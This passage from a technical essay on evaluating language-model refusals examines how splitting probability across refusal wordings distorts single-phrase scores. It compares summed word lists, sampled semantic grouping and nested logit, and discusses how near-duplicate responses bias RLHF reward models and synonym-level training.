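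The study's retraining experiment gives a rough check. After training on all 200 examples, the average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts rose from 0.631 to 0.983, or 35 percentage points. On a subset of 100 harmful prompts, the refusal rate, as scored by a language-model judge, rose from 74% to 97%, or 23 points. We would expect the probability to rise more than the refusal rate if the model both refused more often and settled on the trained phrase, though 100 prompts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

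Habibi and colleagues then used the influence scores to remove training examples that seemed to push in the wrong direction. Removing the 86 automatically flagged examples raised judged accuracy from 79.5% to 80.0%, which is one more correct answer out of 200. Removing 34 examples that human reviewers had picked from a flagged list raised it to 84.0%. They didn't compare these results with removing examples at random, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped.

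### Scores summed over word lists

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, chose a target much closer to the family log-odds. They asked which parts of a network recognise a harmful request and which parts turn that recognition into a refusal. Their refusal score uses a list R of refusal tokens and a list C of compliance tokens:

score = ln Σ_{r in R} exp(u_r) − ln Σ_{c in C} exp(u_c)

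This is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal list's total probability to the compliance list's. If "I can't" and "Sorry" are both in the refusal list, R, the style switch between them scores zero. Averaging the logits in each list, as Park and colleagues did, would also give zero here, but not for every change in how probability is split within a list.

A token in neither list has a gradient of zero. An unlisted refusal therefore neither raises nor lowers the target, whereas it would lower log p("I can't"). The compliance list is less reliable than the refusal list, because compliant replies begin in more varied ways. Suppose refusals have probability 0.2, and compliance is divided equally between "Here", which is listed, and "The", which isn't. If a component shifts half the probability of "Here" to "The", the score rises by 0.69, although the model refuses as often as before. Comparing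 the refusal list with the rest of the vocabulary would avoid this.

Weng and colleagues computed the score from the network's intermediate activations before and after each component added its output. The differences add up exactly to the total change across the network. They separated the contributions of attention layers from those of MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position in the text separately, and compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. In all 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the MLP layers contributed more to refusing harmful prompts after tuning than before. In every tuned model, they also contributed more than the attention layers did.

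Unlike Habibi and colleagues, they tested whether the results depended on the choice of words. They repeated the analysis on three models with a target based on the single token "I", and with lists of three or eight words on each side that best distinguished refusals from compliance in each model's own replies. The table gives the total contribution of the attention layers followed by that of the MLP layers:

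| Word lists | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −0.05 / 12.32 | −1.94 / 16.73 | −1.46 / 18.28 |
| "I" as the only refusal token | 3.84 / 11.10 | 0.47 / 15.39 | −2.19 / 19.57 |
| Three words per side | 0.47 / 14.65 | −0.52 / 15.40 | −0.83 / 19.50 |
| Eight words per side | 0.51 / 14.61 | 7.73 / 7.16 | 3.08 / 13.21 |

The MLP layers contributed more than attention in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Qwen3-8B with eight words per side, where attention contributed slightly more, although its contribution had been negative under the original lists. So the general pattern is robust, but the contribution attributed to one type of layer in one model can depend almost entirely on the word list.

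The longer list may have gone wrong because Weng and colleagues took its words from the first eight tokens of each reply but measured the score just before the first token. The list for Qwen3-8B includes "request" and "illegal", which appear in refusals but seldom begin them. Attention layers could raise the logits of such words just by passing on the topic of the prompt. This is a guess, but it suggests that a summed target should include only wordings that the model could plausibly produce at the position measured.

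Weng and colleagues also checked the models' written replies. They copied attention outputs from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones, and a language-model judge counted refusals. In Gemma4-12B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14 to 58 out of 100, then fell to 16 when the researchers restored the original outputs of certain later MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, the counts were 11, 39 and 14. A change of phrasing alone can't produce these results if the judge recognises refusals in any wording. But in Qwen3.5-9B the counts were 29, 29 and 31, so the intervention had no visible effect on that model's behaviour.

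## Summing, sampling and nesting as remedies

Evaluators can handle competing wordings in three main ways. They can sum the probabilities of a list of wordings, which gives a lower bound on the family probability. They can sample full responses and group them by meaning, which estimates the family probability without a list. Or they can use nested logit, a choice model that groups similar options and predicts what happens when someone adds or removes one. Nested logit is the natural solution to the red-bus/blue-bus problem, but it gives the wrong answer for an ordinary refusal rate.

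| Remedy | Question it answers | What it needs | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over a list | How much probability do these wordings hold on this prompt? | Token probabilities and a list | Missing wordings, and listed wordings that don't belong |
| Sampling and grouping | How often does the model behave this way? | Many responses and a judge | Chance, and the judge's mistakes |
| Nested logit | How would choices change if the options changed? | Choices from several sets of options | Wrong groups, or a wrong estimate of similarity |

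### Sums and best phrases

To give a lower bound, a list must not count any reply twice. Suppose a reply begins with "I can't" with probability 0.30, "I can't help" with probability 0.20 and "Sorry" with probability 0.25. Every reply that begins with "I can't help" also begins with "I can't", so the 0.30 already includes the 0.20, and the total is 0.55, not 0.75.

Deciding which wordings to include in the sum is harder. Weng and colleagues sum over eight refusal tokens: "I", "Sorry", "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize" and "won't". This can't count a reply twice, because a reply has only one first token. But refusals seldom begin with "can't" or "unable", so the total before the first token is probably little more than the probability of "I" and "Sorry". "I" also begins offers of help.

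Some evaluators use the best-scoring phrase instead of the sum. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports both for harmful prompts in four African languages. Each prompt had a literal translation and a version adapted to the local culture. The best-phrase score is the highest log-probability per token of any listed refusal, and the sum is the total probability of all of them:

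| Language | Best phrase, literal | Best phrase, adapted | Sum, literal | Sum, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −1.280 | −1.294 | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Hausa | −1.563 | −1.550 | 3.57% | 3.95% |
| Swahili | −1.742 | −1.757 | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Twi | −2.512 | −2.506 | 0.23% | 0.23% |

Amharic ranks first by best-phrase score but last by summed score, and Hausa's summed score is about 20 times as high. Adapting the prompts in Swahili lowered one score and raised the other, though both changes are tiny.

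Splitting may not be the cause of the reversal, because the best-phrase score also divides a phrase's log-probability by its length in tokens. A five-token phrase averaging −1.28 per token scores higher than a two-token phrase averaging −1.563, even though the first has a probability of about 0.17% and the second 4.4%. According to the study, tokenisers break Amharic into more pieces, so phrase length alone could reverse the order.

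Correcting for length is reasonable when comparing how strongly models lean towards refusal in different languages. But a sampled model produces a phrase less often if the phrase has many improbable tokens, so an evaluator who wants to know how often the model refuses shouldn't correct for length.

The sums averaged about 1% across languages, and the researchers conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. But a sum is only a lower bound on the probability of refusal, so the result supports the weaker claim that the listed refusals are rare. When the researchers asked Llama in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, it began "Sina uwezo", roughly "I don't have the ability". They judged that this reply showed concern for safety, but the sum would include it only if that opening were on the list. They acknowledge that the sum also misses refusals in an unexpected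 language.

Scoring each answer by its best paraphrase can also favour one answer over another by accident. When Janeiro and colleagues did this with multiple-choice answers, a small English model's log-probabilities on ARC-Easy rose by an average of 1.50 for right answers and 1.79 for wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On ARC-Challenge in Spanish, the rises were 1.83 and 1.71 respectively, and accuracy went up by 4.0 points. The changes in accuracy seem to depend on small differences in how naturally the tests' writers worded right and wrong answers.

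### Sampling and grouping by meaning

Semantic entropy is the best-known method that groups sampled answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in the 2023 paper *Semantic Uncertainty*. They sample several answers to a question, use a second model to group answers that imply each other, and add up the probability in each group g. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ_g P(g) ln P(g)

If a model has three refusing replies and two complying ones, each with probability 0.2, the entropy over strings is ln 5, or 1.61. Grouping the replies by whether they refuse or comply gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an entropy of 0.67, which leaves out uncertainty about wording.

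Entropy measures how evenly the model's probability is spread across groups of paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether the model usually refuses. A model that refuses 40% of the time has the same entropy, 0.67, as one that refuses 60% of the time, and a model that always refuses has the same entropy as one that never does. To calculate a refusal rate, the evaluator needs the probability of each group, and someone still has to decide which groups are refusals.

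Small samples can also miss whole groups of responses. A group with a true probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. More samples help, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

If token probabilities are available, an evaluator can combine sampling with summing. Sampling identifies openings that the model uses, and one pass through the model for each opening gives its exact probability. The sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of refusal, however the evaluator found the openings, provided that they lead only to refusals and don't overlap. Chance affects how complete the list of openings is, but not the probabilities computed for them.

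### Nested logit

McFadden set out a way to relax the independence assumption in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*. Homes in the same neighbourhood are obvious near-substitutes, so he applied the logit formula to groups of similar options. In nested logit, each option k still has utility V_k + ε_k, but the errors within a group can be related:

P(ε_1 ≤ x_1, …, ε_n ≤ x_n) = exp(−[Σ_k exp(−x_k / m)]^m)

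The parameter m lies between 0 and 1. At m = 1, the formula becomes a product of separate extreme-value distributions, so the errors are independent. Lower values make the errors more correlated, and *Multiple Choice*, a textbook chapter, gives their correlation as 1 − m².

To find how often someone chooses from the group, we need the distribution of its best utility. The best utility is at most t exactly when every ε_k is at most t − V_k. Substituting these limits gives

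P(best ≤ t) = exp(−[Σ_k exp((V_k − t) / m)]^m) = exp(−S e^(−t))

where

S = [Σ_k exp(V_k / m)]^m

This is an ordinary extreme-value distribution shifted up by ln S. The whole group therefore competes with other groups as if it were one option of strength S, and Luce's formula applies to the groups:

P(group) = S / (sum of S over all groups)

*Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* multiplies the probability of choosing a group by a second logit formula for the choice within the group, exp(V_j / m) / Σ_k exp(V_k / m). Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore holds between two members of one group but fails between a member and an outsider, because adding a near-duplicate of the member changes the odds between them.

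At m = 1, the group's strength is the plain sum of its members' strengths. To see what happens as m approaches 0, write V_max for the highest utility in the group:

S = exp(V_max) × [Σ_k exp((V_k − V_max) / m)]^m

The sum in square brackets lies between 1 and n, so its m-th power approaches 1, which leaves only the strength of the best member. With n equal duplicates, S = n^m exp(V), and

ln S = V + m ln n

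If a chooser starts out equally likely to pick either of two options, duplicating one of them has these effects:

| m | Rise in log-strength, 2 copies | Chance of choosing a copy, 2 copies | Chance of choosing a copy, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Luce) | 0.69 | 67% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 59% | 74% |
| 0.16 | 0.11 | 53% | 58% |
| Near 0 (Debreu) | 0 | 50% | 50% |

### An estimate from the Jev experiment

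Rajput and colleagues suggest fitting a nested logit to Jev as future work. Their published averages allow a rough version. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the right label's log-odds against both wrong wordings fell by 0.110. If the two wordings were equal duplicates, the fall would be m ln 2, so

m = 0.110 / 0.693 ≈ 0.16

The confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.060 to 0.163, which corresponds to values of m from 0.09 to 0.24.

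But the duplicates weren't equal, because the paraphrase received only about a third of the pair's probability. The nested logit formula can allow for this. If the original wording keeps a share q of the group's probability after the paraphrase is added, the group's log-strength rises by −m ln q. The average of −ln q is the gap between the two shifts that Rajput and colleagues report, 0.365 + 0.110 = 0.475, so m is about 0.110 / 0.475, or 0.23.

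Their two comparison systems give a useful check:

| System | Right label against original wrong wording | Right label against both wrong wordings | m, assuming equal duplicates | m, using the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.365 | −0.110 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Kev-4B | +0.005 | −0.56 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | −0.01 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

Kev-4B scores each option independently, so its m should be 1. The formula that assumes equal duplicates gives 0.81, while the corrected formula gives 0.99. The corrected value for Qwen is also about 1, so its average dilution matched Luce's rule, although its odds on individual texts changed a lot.

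These are illustrations based on averages, not fitted models. Nested logit also fails to describe some of Jev's behavior. An unrelated news topic would presumably form its own group and leave the odds between the two original labels unchanged, but those odds changed. Listing the paraphrase first instead of last increased the right label's gain over the original wrong wording from 0.36 to 0.57, although the formula has no term for position. There is no good reason to apply a value of 0.16 or 0.23 to a language model's refusals.

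### Why refusal rates need the plain sum

The earlier model begins its replies with "I can't", "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A reply can't begin with both "I can't" and "Sorry", so their probabilities add and the model refuses 60% of the time, however similar the two wordings are.

Treating the three probabilities as strengths and nesting the refusals would understate the refusal rate. With m = 0.16, the refusal group has strength 0.3 × 2^0.16 = 0.335, and the calculated refusal rate is 0.335 / (0.335 + 0.4), or 46%. As m approaches 0, it falls to 43%. Both figures wrongly imply that the model usually complies.

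The model's probabilities describe what it does with the options it already has, so they already reflect any splitting or dilution. Discounting the duplicates again would remove refusals that users actually receive. The mistake is understandable, because the softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, and Debreu's objection shows that adding up strengths can exaggerate the appeal of a duplicated option. But Debreu was criticising predictions about a set of options that nobody had yet offered.

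Nesting is useful when the set of options is about to change. In the earlier example of a ban on "Sorry", the refusal rate was 43% after renormalising and 60% for a model trained on text without the word. Nested logit can predict rates between these two. Removing one of two equal refusals divides the odds of refusing by 2^m, so with m = 0.16 the predicted rate is 57%. This prediction applies to a retrained model or a human writer, not to software that deletes the token after the softmax.

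### Inferring preferences from choices

Duplicates also cause problems when developers use people's choices to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses with high predicted reward. The usual reward model predicts choices with Luce's formula, using the reward in place of V.

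Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give an example similar to the bus example, in which the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs, adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" lowers the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third.

The same assumption distorts rewards when developers infer them from choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer idea A and 40% prefer idea B, and each person sees two wordings of A and one of B. They choose each wording of A 30% of the time and B 40% of the time. Luce's formula gives B a reward 0.29 higher than either wording of A, and training pushes the model towards the less popular idea. With one wording of each, the formula would correctly give A a reward 0.41 higher than B.

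A nested logit that grouped the two wordings of A would use their combined 60%. Writing V_A for the reward of either wording,

V_A − V_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) − m ln 2 = 0.41 − 0.69m

For any m below about 0.58, A correctly has the higher reward. The plain sum (m = 1) is the wrong choice here because the number of available wordings is not evidence of what people like.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-4, standing in for human judges, chose GPT-4's longer answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each training question had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model favoured GPT-3.5's answers. Because the demonstration used one prompt and simulated judges, it doesn't estimate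 how often the problem occurs.

They say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the standard method, which uses pairs. But they prove that two other methods can fail even with pairs, because those methods compare the probabilities of individual responses. One of them, inclusive learning, aims to make a model reflect the range of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer idea A, it makes each wording of A 1.5 times as probable as each wording of B. With ten equally likely wordings of A and n of B, the trained model expresses A with probability

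P(A) = 15 / (15 + n)

This is 60% when B also has ten wordings, but 13% when B has 100. The same single-wording error is now part of a training objective.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) argue that near-duplicates also matter in standard pairwise training, because people disagree. When the data include every pair equally often, the usual method ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others, so adding copies of one response gives comparisons against it more weight in that average.

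For instance, suppose 60% of people prefer a refusal to partial help, 60% prefer a refusal to full help, and 70% prefer partial help to full help. The average win rates are 0.60 for the refusal and 0.55 for partial help. If the dataset has three paraphrases of the full answer instead of one, the refusal still averages 0.60, but partial help rises to (0.4 + 3 × 0.7) / 4 = 0.625 and ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

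Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In this example, weighting each paraphrase by a third would restore the 0.55. They prove that their method limits the effect of near-duplicates. In a case study on one prompt, with language models as judges, added duplicates affected their method much less than they affected the standard one. Users of the method don't have to sort responses into fixed groups, but they still have to choose a measure of similarity.

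### Where a family ends

All these remedies depend on which responses count as the same behaviour. "I can't help with that" and "I won't help with that" both deny the user an answer, so a study of access to dangerous information can treat them as one family. A study of honesty might need to separate them, because a model that says it can't do something it is able to do has made a false statement. If the probabilities of "I can't" and "I won't" change from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.5, the summed refusal score stays at 0.6.

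As a practical test, two wordings belong in different families if moving all the probability from one to the other would change the evaluator's conclusion.

Partial help is harder to classify. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that Llama, when asked in English to help open a fake bank account, gave general information about opening accounts, said it couldn't assist with opening a real one, and then offered to guide the user through the process. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether this was a refusal. Qwen answered one Twi prompt with "Je suis désolé" and a guess that the question was in Wolof. A list of refusal phrases that included French apologies would count this as a refusal, though the model seems not to have understood the prompt.

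The choice of boundary can reverse a comparison even with perfect probabilities. Take two models with these responses to a prompt:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and gives nothing useful | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Begins with a refusal, then answers in full | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gives partial help, without opening with a refusal | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Answers in full | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If only the first row counts as refusal, the rates are 0.50 and 0.30. Counting every reply that opens with a refusal gives 0.60 and 0.35. Counting every reply that withholds something gives 0.70 and 0.75, which makes Model 2 look more cautious. Reporting the four rows separately lets readers apply their own definition.

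*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, counts a response as a refusal only when the model explicitly declines and provides nothing substantive. By this definition, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The definition suits a study of whether patients get an answer, but it would not detect a model that had started to withhold important details.

The family of compliant responses needs its own definition, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which tests partly translated prompts, therefore recommends examining unsafe compliance separately when refusals fall.

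Replies that begin with a refusal and then comply also break the lower bound from summing. To correct for them, an evaluator can sample continuations of each listed opening w and estimate r(w), the fraction that end up as refusals. The corrected total is

Σ_w p(w) × r(w)

If "I can't" has probability 0.60 and 170 of 200 sampled continuations are refusals, the phrase adds 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.51 to the total. The total is now an estimate with sampling error rather than a guaranteed bound, but it no longer counts full answers as refusals.

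### Training on sums of synonyms

Some researchers now train language models on the summed probability of synonyms. This could make single-wording scores harder to compare between models. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, further trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, they replaced some or all of the usual loss, −log p of the word in the text, with

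loss = −log Σ p(t), summed over the word and its synonyms in that context

In "this sticker can be placed here", the synonyms of "placed" include "put" and "attached". If "placed" has probability 0.3 and "put" has 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities would not change the loss.

Zhang and colleagues describe the loss as encouraging the model to spread probability across synonyms, but the loss depends only on the synonyms' total probability. Its gradient slightly favours the most probable synonym. If F is the set of synonyms, P(F) is their total probability and q(j) is synonym j's share of that total, a training step raises the logit of j in proportion to q(j) × [1 − P(F)], at least when the logits can move independently. In the example, the logit of "placed" rises three times as much as that of "put". Ordinary training would instead move the shares towards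 the frequencies of the words in the text.

Training of this kind could therefore change a single-wording score without changing behaviour. For example, a model might refuse 60% of the time, with a probability of 0.54 for "I can't" and 0.06 for all other refusals. If further training made both 0.30, log p("I can't") would fall by 0.59, but the summed score and the judged refusal rate would stay the same.

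*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) gives an example of probability shifting between synonyms. The method uses a fixed set of 9,061 groups of words with shared meanings and adds a reward for the right group to ordinary training. After the text "practice the following sun", the small Llama model they trained gave "safety" a probability of 34.0% with ordinary training and 25.5% with the added reward, while "protection" rose from 38.6% to 42.1%. The total for "safety" and its three synonyms also fell, from at least 73.6% (the sum for three of the four words) to 71.4%.

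Both studies found that single-word probabilities rose on average. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, perplexity on nouns, verbs and adjectives fell below that of models with ordinary further training, so the exact word in the text became more probable. It was less probable only than in models trained to give extra weight to that word. Zheng and Shani report that, at the held-out positions their method targets, the observed word was 2.6 to 3.8 times as probable as after ordinary training.

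Neither study tested refusals. Both applied the new loss to single-token nouns, verbs and adjectives, while refusals differ from one another mostly in phrases of several tokens. It is still unknown whether concept-level training would change how a model words its refusals. Developers who adopt it can check by sampling refusals before and after training and comparing the share that begin with "I can't".
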